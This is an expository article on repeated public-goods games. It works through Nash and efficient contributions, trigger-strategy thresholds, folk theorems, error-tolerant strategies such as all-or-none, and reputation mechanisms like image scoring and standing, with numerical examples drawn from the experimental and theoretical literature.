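# Reputation and Loyalty Mechanisms in Repeated Public-Goods Games

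## The public-goods game and the gap between selfish and efficient contributions

In a public-goods game, each member of a group privately decides how much to contribute to a common pool, and everyone receives an equal share of the return, whatever they contributed. Economists use the game to think about street lighting, open-source software and other goods that are hard to withhold from people who contributed nothing. Each member does best by letting the others contribute, but if everyone does this, the group ends up poorer than if everyone had contributed. Taking the shared return while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding.

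When the same people play repeatedly, they can respond to what they have seen each other do. Much of the research on the repeated game concerns three such responses: reputations based on remembered behaviour, scores that rise with past contributions and earn a bonus, and rewards that members give each other.

### One game in numbers

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put people in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens per round. A member could keep the tokens or put any number of them into the pool, and every token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, the contributor included. With g₁ to g₄ standing for the four contributions, member i earns

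payoff of i = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

The factor 0.4 is the marginal per-capita return, m, which is the amount each member gets back from one unit in the pool. A token is worth 1 to its owner if kept. If contributed, it is worth 0.4 to the owner and 1.6 to the group, so contributing it lowers the owner's earnings by 0.6 and raises the group's total earnings by 0.6. These amounts do not depend on what the other members do.

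| Situation | This member earns | Each other member earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| All contribute 20 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| This member alone contributes nothing, the others 20 | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| This member alone contributes 20, the others nothing | 8 | 28 | 92 |

A player earns 12 tokens more by free-riding than by contributing fully, whether the other three players all contribute fully (44 against 32) or all free-ride (20 against 8).

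The conflict exists only when m lies between 1/n and 1, where n is the group size. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) expresses this condition using the multiplier, n × m, which must lie between 1 and n. If the multiplier is below 1, the pool returns less than members put in, so nobody should contribute. If it is above n, even a selfish member gains by contributing. The four-member game, with m = 0.4, has a multiplier of 1.6. Two people with the same m would have a multiplier of 0.8 and no reason to run a pool.

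Researchers have reused these numbers so often that *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) calls them the traditional parameters. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) used the same game, with 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6, for agents built on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### Nash contribution, efficient contribution and the gap between them

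The Nash contribution is the contribution from which no member gains by deviating alone when the group plays once. In the four-member game it is zero. The efficient contribution is the one that maximises the members' total payoff, here all 20 tokens. Any observed level of contribution then has a place between the two:

share of the gap closed = (observed − Nash) / (efficient − Nash).

A group that averages 8 tokens has closed 40 per cent of the gap. In this game, that share equals the fraction of tokens that members contribute. The formula only becomes useful when the Nash contribution is above zero, which happens when the pool has diminishing returns.

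Suppose the four members still have 20 tokens each, but each now receives 4 times the square root of the number of tokens in the pool. When the pool holds G tokens, one more is worth 2/√G to its contributor. Keeping a token is worth 1, so even selfish members contribute until G = 4. An added token is worth four times as much to the whole group as to its contributor, so the group gains from further contributions until G = 64. If the members contribute equally, each contributes 1 token in the Nash equilibrium and gets a payoff of 27. The efficient contribution is 16 tokens each, which gives each member a payoff of 36.

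Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, give the general version for a team of n members whose output is ω times the total contribution raised to a power β below 1. If each unit contributed costs c, self-interested members contribute a total of (ωβ/nc)^(1/(1−β)), while the efficient total is (ωβ/c)^(1/(1−β)). The efficient total is larger by a factor of n^(1/(1−β)), which grows with the size of the team and equals 16 when n = 4 and β = 1/2.

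A cap on contributions can hide most of this shortfall. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), by the same two researchers, describes a software platform for training learning agents that includes such a game. Four agents contribute up to 50 units each, with ω = 25, β = 0.7 and c = 1. These values put the selfish total at about 137, or 34 each. (The paper prints an individual figure about a tenth as large, which does not follow from its own formula.) The efficient total is far above the 200 units that the agents can supply, so the best they can do is contribute 50 each. An agent that contributes 42 units looks generous because it gives 84 per cent of its limit, but it has closed only about half of the gap between 34 and 50.

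Closing a given share of the gap in contributions can also recover a different share of the lost payoff. In the linear game the two shares are equal, because every token that all members contribute raises the average payoff by the same 0.6. In the square-root game, members who contribute 7 tokens each have closed 40 per cent of the gap in contributions, but they earn about 34.2, which is 80 per cent of the way from 27 to 36, because the early tokens raise payoffs the most. The two measures also differ when members spend tokens on rewarding or punishing each other, since a group can contribute everything and still waste part of the proceeds. Some studies report results on the payoff scale. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language-model agents to cooperate, sets 0 at the payoff from everyone defecting (in a public-goods game, contributing nothing)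 and 1 at the payoff from everyone cooperating.

### Repetition and the phrase "above-Nash"

Repetition alone does not rescue a selfish group if its members know when the game will end. Fehr and Gächter announced exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no future to protect, so a selfish member contributes nothing. Everyone can foresee this, which means that nothing done in round nine will affect round ten, and so a selfish member contributes nothing in round nine either. The argument runs back to round one. (Real groups start well above zero, though their contributions usually decline.)

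The argument starts from the last round. Theorists remove that starting point by letting chance decide after each round whether another follows. The probability that one does is the continuation probability, δ. Tewolde and colleagues used δ = 0.8 in their main experiments, so a group could expect four more rounds after the current one, however many it had already played. A payoff due t rounds from now counts for δᵗ of its face value, so δ enters the calculation in the same way as a discount factor, though it reflects uncertainty instead of impatience.

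Suppose the four members follow a plan in which each contributes 20 as long as everyone has done so in every earlier round, and nothing forever after the first shortfall. A member who free-rides gains 12 tokens at once, then earns 20 instead of 32 in each later round. If later rounds are likely enough, these losses outweigh the gain, and a selfish member does best by contributing. The one-shot deviation test determines how likely they must be by checking whether a member gains by departing from the plan in a single round and returning to it afterwards. The threat to stop contributing is credible because once the others have stopped, no member gains by contributing alone.

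Contributions of 20 are thus "above Nash" only in a single round. In the repeated game they are equilibrium behaviour, and no member needs to be generous or confused to make them. Tewolde and colleagues state the general result. If an outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the single game does, then players can reach those payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game when δ is high enough. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by deviating after any history, including histories that equilibrium play would never produce.

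Everyone always free-riding is also an equilibrium at any δ, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that a given group will achieve it. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many experiments on the two-person version of the problem, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found that cooperation was more likely when an equilibrium could support it.

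Authors also use "above-Nash" to describe different situations. Pant and Yu use it for agents that receive an extra payoff for sustained contributions, and they compute the Nash benchmark without that payoff. Their agents may well be in equilibrium, but in a game with different payoffs. Experimenters instead observe contributions above the single-round equilibrium and must explain them. Kumakawa, Saijo and Yamato, in *Isolating and identifying motivations*, list decision errors, cooperation and altruism as possible causes. Errors are especially hard to identify in the linear game because nobody can contribute less than zero, so every error looks like cooperation. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2008) raises this concern about the contributions that persist in linear experiments even after 60 rounds, and turns to games whose equilibrium lies away from the boundary.

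### Who acts, and on what information

Reputation is information about a member's past conduct that others use to decide how to act. They need a record that they can tie to a person. Direct reciprocity means treating others according to how they treated you, and indirect reciprocity means treating them according to how they treated third parties. Indirect reciprocity matters when partners change. In the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, for example, agents in the reputation condition met new partners every round and saw how those partners had behaved before.

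Keeping a group together is not enough to create such a record. Fehr and Gächter left some groups of four unchanged for ten rounds, but wherever members could see individual contributions, the screen listed the other three in a random order each round. Members could therefore respond to the group's history but not to an individual's. In a public-goods game, a member who answers a free-rider by contributing less to the pool hurts the two faithful contributors just as much. Responding to one person alone requires a separate channel, such as refusing help outside the pool or choosing other partners.

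An accumulated score replaces the members' own responses with a fixed rule. The rule converts each member's contributions over the last k rounds, the memory window, into a loyalty score θ between 0 and 1, and the member receives θ times a bonus B. With a window of five rounds, someone who contributed 20, 20, 20, 0 and 0 has a score of 0.6, so a bonus of 10 tokens would bring 6. Members don't have to remember past contributions or want to reward each other, but the scheme needs accurate accounts and a source of funding for the bonus. Tewolde and colleagues restrict their comparison to mechanisms that add no new value to the system, which would exclude a bonus funded by outsiders but allow one that members finance among themselves.

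With reciprocal rewards, members see what others contributed and can choose to reward those who gave. The information can be the same as for a reputation, but members pay for the rewards with their own tokens. A member can therefore free-ride in a new way, by contributing reliably to the pool but leaving others to pay for the rewards. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, a review of experiments and models, call such people second-order free-riders and report that many researchers count them among the biggest obstacles to stable rewards and punishments.

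Real arrangements mix these mechanisms. If members can see each other's scores, a score meant to set a bonus also works as a reputation. An experiment that introduces the bonus and the reputation at once cannot show which one raised contributions.

### Three things called loyalty

The loyalty score is the most mechanical of the three. Pant and Yu calculate it as an agent's average contribution over a window of past rounds, divided by the maximum contribution. A member who doesn't care about the group can still earn a perfect score by contributing the maximum in every round of the window. A devoted member who has just joined has no score yet.

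In their earlier paper, Yu and Pant use the same symbol, θ, for a different quantity, the degree to which a member identifies with the team and counts its welfare as part of their own. This preference can work without repetition. In the four-member game, a contributed token costs its owner 0.6 and brings the other three members a total of 1.2, so a member who values a teammate's token at more than half of one of their own will contribute everything, even in a single round with strangers. In *A Test of Loyalty*, Foucart and Tan (2023) propose a narrower preference, a psychological cost of defecting from cooperation that is already under way, which they distinguish from reciprocity. In the example, a cost worth more than 12 tokens would keep a member contributing fully, but only once the group had begun to cooperate.

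Loyalty can also mean staying with a group despite an attractive alternative, as *Group Reactions to Disloyal and Loyal Group Members* (2006) defines it. This may help a group survive, but it can also shelter free-riders. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (2024), Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini simulated agents that played two-person games on a network and learned when to drop a partner. Cooperation spread when agents could replace defecting partners quickly enough, and the main obstacle was "loyalty", the habit of keeping every tie whatever the partner did. Evidence that this kind of loyalty harms cooperation therefore does not show whether a bonus for past contributions would help it.

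## Theory: cooperation in a group that keeps meeting

A group can sustain contributions without scores, bonuses or rewards if its members expect to meet again, because they can threaten to stop contributing. Members need those mechanisms only where this threat is too weak, too poorly targeted or too easily set off by accident.

### The one-shot deviation principle

A strategy in a repeated game specifies what a member will contribute after every possible history of play. A member could depart from it in countless ways, such as free-riding in every third round or until the others react. By the one-shot deviation principle, it is enough to check departures that last a single round. If no member can gain, after any history, by departing alone for the next round and then returning to the strategy, no member can gain from a longer departure either, and the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

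To see why, suppose that some complicated departure raised a member's total payoff. Payoffs far in the future count for little, so a version that stops after finitely many rounds must raise it too. The last departure in that version is a one-shot deviation, which by assumption gains nothing, so the member can drop it without loss. The same reasoning removes the departure before that one, and so on until none is left. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, calls the required condition continuity at infinity, meaning that events in the distant future are relatively unimportant. It holds whenever payoffs are bounded and the continuation probability is below 1. Without this condition, the principle can fail. If someone earns a prize only for pressing a button infinitely often, pressing it once gains nothing, so never pressing it passes the one-shot test even though pressing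 it forever would be better.

The test has to cover histories that the strategies would never produce, because those are where members would have to carry out their threats. Suppose the four members of the earlier example agree that if anyone free-rides, each of the others will pay 5 tokens to destroy 15 of the free-rider's. While everyone contributes, the agreement seems to deter free-riding, which would gain a member 12 tokens and lose them 45. But once someone has free-ridden, each of the others does better by keeping the 5 tokens, because paying them changes nothing in later rounds. A member who foresees this can free-ride without expecting punishment. The group could repair the agreement by also threatening members who fail to punish, but that threat has to pass the test too.

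### Trigger strategies and their thresholds

Nobody gains by contributing alone, so members lose nothing by carrying out a threat to stop contributing. Grim trigger, the plan in which one shortfall ends all contributions for good, therefore passes the test after any shortfall, whatever δ is. We then need to check only the histories in which no shortfall has occurred.

There, free-riding gains 12 tokens now and loses 12 in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + ... = δ/(1 − δ), so contributing is at least as good when

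12 ≤ 12 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.5 the group expects one more round after the current one. Keeping back 10 tokens gains a member only 6 and sets off the same collapse as keeping back everything, so a partial shortfall is no more tempting than a full one.

In general, each token held back gains 1 − m at once, and each later round without contributions costs nm − 1 per token. The same comparison then gives

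δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1)).

The fraction compares what a member gains and loses by free-riding for good. The member saves 1 − m per token in every round. From the next round on, the other n − 1 members also keep their tokens, so the free-rider loses m per token from each of them.

Li, Wu and Su prove in *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* that if any subgame-perfect equilibrium sustains full contributions at a given δ, grim trigger does too. This is because a member can always keep all 20 tokens, so no punishment can leave them with less than 20 per round in the long run. In the four-member game, therefore, no threats about the pool can sustain full contributions when δ is below 0.5.

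Their result also covers unequal endowments. If one member has 30 tokens per round and the other three have 20 each, the richer member has more to gain by free-riding but only the same 60 tokens of other people's contributions to lose. That member's threshold is 0.75. With 40 tokens it reaches 1, and no continuation probability is high enough. Equal endowments are not always best when groups overlap, though. Li and colleagues give an example of two three-member pools that share two members. The two people who belong to only one pool need a δ three times as high as the two who belong to both, and shifting some endowment to one of the shared members lowers the δ that the group needs. (The calculation treats a collapse as immediate, although it would take time to spread from pool to pool.)

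Grim trigger punishes a single lapse forever. A milder plan has everyone stop contributing for k rounds and then start again. The free-rider still gains 12 tokens at once but now loses 12 in each of only k rounds, so the plan works in the example when

δ + δ² + ... + δᵏ ≥ 1.

One round of punishment is never enough, because δ is below 1. Two rounds need a δ of about 0.62, three need 0.54 and four need 0.52, so most of the deterrent effect comes from the early rounds. With other values of m and n, the sum has to reach (1 − m)/(nm − 1), which is large when the pool returns little. If m were 0.3 in the four-member group, this ratio would be 3.5, and a four-round punishment would work only above a δ of about 0.95, compared with 0.78 for grim trigger.

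### Larger groups

Whether cooperation is harder in a larger group depends on how m changes as members join. Some goods, such as a radio broadcast, are worth as much to each user however many there are, so m stays fixed. Others, such as a shared harvest, have to be divided, so the multiplier r = mn stays fixed and m shrinks as the group grows.

| Members | Threshold with m fixed at 0.4 | Threshold with r fixed at 1.6 |
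|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

With m fixed, the gain from free-riding stays the same while the contributions at stake grow with every new member. With r fixed, the formula becomes (n − r)/(r(n − 1)), which rises towards 1/r, here 0.625. In a very large group, a free-rider keeps almost the full value of each token, then loses r − 1 per token in each later round if cooperation collapses.

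Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision in a repeated game setting*, found a result like that in the first column. In his model the level of provision is fixed, and the critical discount factor goes to 0 as the group grows. Small changes to such models can reverse the conclusion. Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, added a small fixed cost of taking part to a model of an industry lobbying for a tariff, and cooperation then necessarily broke down in large groups. If members instead consumed a fully divisible good directly, cooperation could survive the same cost. In Wang and Zudenkova's *Non-monotonic group-size effect in repeated provision of public goods* (2016), members are sometimes unable to contribute. Group growth then supports cooperation in one way but also strengthens the usual incentive to free-ride, which dominates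 in relatively large groups. There is therefore no general law that small groups cooperate more easily, at least in terms of thresholds.

### What the folk theorem allows

James Friedman proved in 1971 that grim trigger can also sustain cooperation in other games. It can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the single round, if δ is high enough. In *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham outline a proof that uses the same threat, which is to play that Nash equilibrium forever once anyone deviates.

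Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result in 1986 to outcomes that give each player more than the worst payoff the others can force on them, under a mild condition on the available payoffs. Forcing the worst payoff on someone may hurt the punishers, so the strategies have to reward those who go through with it. In the version Manea (2016) describes in *Repeated Games*, everyone plays the agreed outcome until someone deviates. The others then hold that player to the worst payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and a punisher who deviates becomes the next target. Afterwards everyone except the original culprit permanently receives a slightly higher payoff. In the linear public-goods game these strategies add no new payoffs, because the worst payoff the others can force on a member is 20, the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

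Theorems of this kind are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the original version long before anyone published it. They are weak as predictions because they allow so many outcomes. In the four-member game, any equal contribution from 0 to 20 tokens can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.5, because halving everyone's contribution halves both the gain from free-riding and the loss from a collapse. Unequal contributions can also be an equilibrium. If three members contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth never contributes, the contributors earn 24 each, more than the 20 they would earn if no one contributed. A contributor who stopped would gain 12 at once and lose 4 in each later round, so the arrangement holds when δ is at least 0.75. At δ = 0.8, the theory is therefore consistent with closing all, three quarters or none of the gap between selfish and efficient contributions.

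Whether cooperating is worth the risk depends on how confident a member is in the others. Suppose a member believes that each of the others will play grim trigger with probability p and otherwise never contribute. Grim trigger earns 12 tokens less than never contributing in the first round. It earns 12 more in each later round, but only if all three others also play it, which has probability p³. At δ = 0.8 the group expects four later rounds, so grim trigger is worth playing when 48 × p³ is at least 12, or when p is at least 0.63. With the same threshold of 0.5, p needs to be only 0.25 in a two-member group but 0.84 in a nine-member group. These numbers assume that members see the others' choices as independent. If they expect the others to all act alike, 0.25 is enough at any group size.

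Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, call this risk strategic uncertainty. They tested whether it matters by having people play in groups of two to nine, with payoffs chosen so that the minimum δ was the same for every group size. Cooperation still fell as groups grew. A low threshold therefore makes cooperation possible in a large group without making it likely, and much of the difficulty is getting everyone to believe that the others will start cooperating.

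### A known last round

The argument that cooperation unravels from a known last round depends on that round having only one equilibrium. The linear game has only one, in which nobody contributes. In the earlier square-root example, however, selfish members contribute 4 tokens in total, and any split of those tokens is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone contributes 1, each earns 27. If one member contributes all 4, that member earns 24 and the others earn 28 each.

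A group can use the difference between equilibria as a threat even when it knows it will play exactly ten rounds. The members contribute the efficient 16 tokens each for six rounds and 1 token each for the last four. Anyone who free-rides must contribute the 4 tokens alone in every remaining round. Free-riding in round six raises the member's payoff from 36 to about 47.7, a gain of 11.7, but loses 3 tokens in each of the last four rounds, 12 in all. Free-riding earlier loses the member even more. The threat is credible because each punishment round is a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna proved a general version of this result in 1985.

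When everyone knows which round is last and the single round has only one equilibrium, selfish players who reason backward from the end won't cooperate. Cooperation may still be possible if members doubt that everyone is selfish. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982, for the two-person dilemma, that a small chance of facing a partner who returns cooperation can make selfish players cooperate until near the end, because they would lose the partner's goodwill if they revealed their selfishness early. Experimenters who want to avoid a known last round end the game at random.

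### Mistakes and noisy observation

People sometimes free-ride by accident, or seem to. If each of four members does so in 1 per cent of rounds, grim trigger will permanently end cooperation after about 25 rounds on average. Between two people, tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is more forgiving but still does poorly. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, when errors are rare, tit-for-tat cooperates with a copy of itself in half of all rounds, and grim trigger in none.

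Both rules are memory-one strategies, which means that a player's choice depends only on the previous round. Li and Hao (2018) explain in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games* that in a group of n players, such a strategy consists of 2n probabilities of contributing, one for each combination of the player's own last choice and the number of others who contributed. A strategy for a group of four therefore has eight probabilities.

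Tit-for-tat works less well in groups. Suppose each member of a group of four contributes only if all three others did so in the last round, and Ann fails to contribute once by mistake. In the next round Ann contributes, because she saw three contributions, but the other three do not. Everyone has now seen someone fail to contribute, so nobody contributes again. *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018) rules out the group version of tit-for-tat for this reason.

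The all-or-none strategy recovers much faster. A member contributes after a round in which everyone contributed or nobody did, and keeps their tokens after a mixed round. If Ann slips, the round is mixed, so nobody contributes in the next one, and everyone contributes in the round after that. The group also recovers from one kind of faulty observation. If Ben wrongly believes that Ann fell short, he alone keeps his tokens in the next round. That round is mixed, so nobody contributes in the following one, and then everyone contributes again.

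Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, simulated a population that could use any strategy based on the number of contributors in the previous round. Members copied successful strategies and sometimes made errors in carrying them out. The all-or-none rule prevailed in groups of two to ten. When errors became frequent, the successful strategies grew more tolerant and also contributed after nearly unanimous rounds. The main results used m = 0.85, however, so a free-rider saved only 0.15 per token and one round of punishment was a strong deterrent. In the four-member game with m = 0.4, one round of punishment is too short to deter free-riding at any δ below 1.

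A longer memory solves this problem. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, define a version of all-or-none that contributes only if each of the last k rounds was unanimous. Any strategy behaves like this version if it keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation, returns to cooperation soon after a mistake, and answers exploitation with at least k rounds of defection. The version amounts to the k-round punishment described above, so the same thresholds apply, and k = 2 works in the four-member game when δ is at least 0.62.

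With longer punishments, each mistake interrupts cooperation for more rounds. If each of n members slips with probability ε, the probability that the last k rounds were all unanimous is about (1 − ε)ⁿᵏ, and the group intends to contribute only in that fraction of rounds. For four members, k = 2 and slips in 1 per cent of choices, this is 92 per cent. With ten members it is 82 per cent, and if those ten slip 5 per cent of the time it is 36 per cent. A large group with frequent mistakes can therefore satisfy every equilibrium condition and still spend most of its time punishing. The two-person calculations by Hilbe and colleagues show the same trade-off, with self-cooperation of about 97 per cent for k = 1 and 95 per cent for k = 2.

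All-or-none members can also be exploited by someone who never contributes. With k = 2, three such members would contribute in every third round without ever restoring full cooperation. The permanent free-rider would average 28 tokens per round, compared with about 21 for the others. Nobody gains by becoming that free-rider, since full cooperation pays 32. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed a strategy that aims at full cooperation and never lets the other players do better than its user. Its rules are to cooperate if everyone did, accept punishment for one's own mistake, punish defection, take any chance to restore cooperation, and otherwise defect. Applying them requires remembering the last 2n − 1 rounds, or seven in a group of four.

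There is more evidence on memory in pairs than in groups. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, characterised the two-player strategies that look back n rounds and sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, even against an opponent who remembers more. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that strategies with long memories promote cooperation more effectively than those with short ones. Calculations by Hilbe and colleagues suggest that longer memory matters most when the benefits of cooperation are modest, since one round of memory is enough when they are large. They also found that longer memory added little when players remembered how often others had cooperated but not when. A score that averages past contributions also discards their timing.

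### Punishment that hits everyone

Members cannot withhold contributions from one free-rider alone, and the threat to withhold them is weak unless many members take part. Li and Hao prove that one member's memory-one strategy can make free-riding unprofitable for each of the others only if m is above 1/2. In the four-member game, a free-rider gains 12 tokens per round and loses only 8 if one other member retaliates, so at least two of the three others must retaliate. If the group grows to 100 members and the multiplier stays at 1.6, 62 of the other 99 must retaliate.

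In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied populations in which some people contribute only if enough of their group did so in the previous round. They found that this kind of reciprocity has great difficulty evolving in large groups. If reciprocators require everyone to contribute, they succeed only in groups made up entirely of reciprocators. When one person in ten is a reciprocator and groups form at random, the chance that a reciprocator's group contains only reciprocators is one in a thousand for a group of four and one in a billion for a group of ten. If reciprocators tolerate one free-rider, they do better when they are rare, but one member of each group can then never contribute and still benefit from the others' cooperation.

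The all-or-none results weaken this conclusion but don't overturn it. Pinheiro and colleagues found that all-or-none beats permanent free-riders only once enough of the population uses it, and that the required share falls as the pool's multiplier rises. A few cooperators in a selfish population therefore still have trouble spreading, even though an established group can defend itself.

The damage to faithful members can be much smaller if the culprit makes amends. Suppose a member who free-rides must contribute all 20 tokens in the next round while the others contribute nothing, after which everyone resumes full contributions. In the round of amends, the culprit earns 8 tokens and each of the others earns 28, more than the 20 they would get if the whole group stopped contributing. A free-rider gains 12 tokens now and loses 24 in the next round (earning 8 instead of 32), so they do not come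 out ahead when δ is at least 0.5. Refusing to make amends brings the same gain and loss if the culprit must then make amends in the following round. The other members have no reason to contribute during the round of amends, since they would lose tokens and then have to make amends themselves.

This plan works at the lowest δ possible for any plan, needs only one round of punishment, and compensates the members who did nothing wrong. The others don't need to know who the culprit was, as long as they can see the total and the culprit follows the plan. The plan's weakness is that everyone, including the person who has just broken the rules, must understand and expect the same rather elaborate sequence. Strangers who have never discussed it are unlikely to arrive at it. Refusing the culprit help outside the pool is simpler, if each person's conduct is on record.

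## Theory: reputation when partners change

When group members change from round to round, often only third parties can respond to a free-rider, and they first have to learn what happened. Most of the theory of indirect reciprocity deals with pairs, in which one person can give up some payoff to help the other. This theory is relevant to public-goods games because people who share a pool often need each other's help in other matters.

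### When helping strangers pays

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated a population of players who met in random pairs, one a potential giver and the other a receiver. Helping lowered the giver's payoff by c and raised the receiver's by a larger amount, b. A giver's image score rose by one with each act of help and fell by one with each refusal. Some players, called discriminators, helped only receivers whose score was high enough.

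A simpler version of the model has an exact solution. In it, a person's record is good if they helped the last time they could, and bad if they refused. Discriminators know a partner's record with probability q. They refuse partners whose record they know to be bad and help everyone else. Suppose that everyone discriminates and Ann refuses to help once. She saves c, but until her next turn as a giver, anyone who knows her record will refuse her. She is equally likely to be giver or receiver in each round, so if the game is almost certain to continue, she can expect to be the receiver once before that turn comes. Refusing therefore costs her q × b on average, and helping pays when

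q > c/b.

If help costs 2 tokens and is worth 8, reputation can sustain cooperation only if people know their partners' records more than a quarter of the time. They need to know them more often in shorter games, because a player may never need help again. The average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), where b is the benefit of help, c is its cost and q is the probability of knowing a partner's record. With the same 2 and 8 tokens, that is 1.7 rounds when everyone knows every record, 3 when they know half of them and 11 when they know 30 per cent.

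Knowledge of this kind is harder to maintain in a large population. In one set of simulations, b was 1 and c was 0.1, and about ten randomly chosen people saw each act. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of a population of 20 on average, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100. The chance that a given person saw a given act fell from about a half to about a tenth, which was also the ratio of cost to benefit. (The exact condition belongs to the simpler model, so the match is only rough.)

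Cooperation also rose and fell in cycles when everyone knew every score. Discriminators displaced defectors, but once almost everybody had a good score, players who helped everyone did just as well as discriminators and could spread by chance. Defectors then returned by exploiting them.

### What someone did, and to whom

Image scoring depends only on what the giver did, so if Ben refuses to help a deserving person and Ann then refuses to help Ben, Ann's score falls just as Ben's did. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge that discriminators lower their own scores by refusing, and the loss is large enough to undermine the rule. If Ann expects the others to discriminate, she does better to help Ben, because helping costs her 2 tokens and protects future help worth more than that. The other players have the same incentive, so nobody punishes Ben.

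Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) state the problem generally in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*. A partner's score has no effect on a player's own future payoff, so she will help some partners and refuse others based on their scores only if she is exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. Any small change in costs or in the length of the game removes that indifference.

The standing rule also takes the receiver into account. People lose their good standing if they refuse someone in good standing, but not if they refuse someone in bad standing. Refusing Ben saves Ann 2 tokens and doesn't put her standing at risk, so it is her better choice. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd show that standing can sustain cooperation when people make errors, but image scoring cannot.

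Standing requires more information. To judge Ann's refusal, an observer has to know Ben's standing when she refused him, which depends on the standing of the person Ben had refused, and so on. Clark and colleagues doubt that many groups have this information unless they keep central records or mark offenders visibly. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tested in the laboratory whether people use this information when they have it.

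### Linking the pool to mutual aid

Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, add a second stage to the public-goods game so that members can target individual free-riders. In the first stage, members decide once whether to contribute to a pool. The second stage has several rounds. In each, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give it. After each round, another follows with probability w. A member who did not contribute is permanently in bad standing. A contributor who refuses to help a needy member in good standing also loses good standing, but can regain it by helping later.

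In the familiar group of four, contributing 20 tokens costs a member 12 net. Suppose each member then needs help once, and each of the other three can give help worth 8 tokens at a cost of 2. Everyone then has three chances to give help and three to receive it.

| | Contributes and helps | Neither contributes nor helps |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of contributing | 12 | 0 |
| Cost of helping three others | 6 | 0 |
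| Help received from three others | 24 | 0 |
| Balance | +6 | 0 |

The free-rider saves 18 tokens and loses 24. A free-rider who keeps helping others does even worse, because they still refuse to help in return. The pool runs only once here, so players can't sustain cooperation by threatening to stop contributing, as they can in a fixed group. Instead, the later rounds of mutual aid make contributing worthwhile.

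The example fixes the number of rounds to keep the arithmetic simple. Panchanathan and Boyd leave the end to chance, which avoids the problem of a known last round. If nobody makes errors, free-riding then fails when

(n − 1)/n × (b − c)/(1 − w) > C,

where C is the net cost of contributing. For the group of four, mutual aid has to last more than 2.7 rounds on average.

The model's main attraction is how it deals with second-order free-riding. Henrich and Boyd explain that if punishing is costly, those who leave it to others earn more than the punishers, and punishment dies out. In this model, the three other members punish a free-rider by each keeping 2 tokens they would otherwise have given away, and the free-rider loses 24. Errors even strengthen the arrangement, because when some members fail to help by accident and fall into bad standing, those who refuse them save money, while those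 who help everybody spend 2 tokens for nothing. The group does bear a cost, since three refusals save only 6 tokens and destroy help worth 24.

The condition does not depend on what the pool produces. In the example, members will do anything that costs them less than 18 tokens if they would lose their standing by refusing. A ceremony that cost each of them 15 tokens and benefited nobody would be just as stable as a useful pool, as Panchanathan and Boyd point out. Because reputation can enforce bad norms as well as good ones, the model supports only limited conclusions about efficiency.

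Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model omits people who accept help but give none, and that cooperation breaks down in a simplified version when they enter. The full model has a defence, since a contributor who refuses to help a deserving member loses standing. With w = 0.75, or four rounds on average, one refusal in the example saves 2 tokens but costs about 5.5 in expected help. The objection therefore applies where members record contributions to the pool but ignore later refusals, or where mutual aid is likely to end very soon.

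Mutual aid probably came before any link to the pool, so Panchanathan and Boyd ask whether a few people who insist on the link could spread among people who help each other whether or not they contribute. They find that a few cannot, because a newcomer refuses to help people who don't contribute, and the others see this as unjustified and refuse the newcomer in turn. In the group of four, a lone newcomer pays 12 tokens to the pool, saves 6 by refusing to help and can lose 24 in help, ending up as much as 30 tokens behind the others. Longer mutual aid makes the link more stable once it exists, but harder to introduce. If the link is stable and the pool benefits the group, people who insist on the link take over when they start as a large enough minority.

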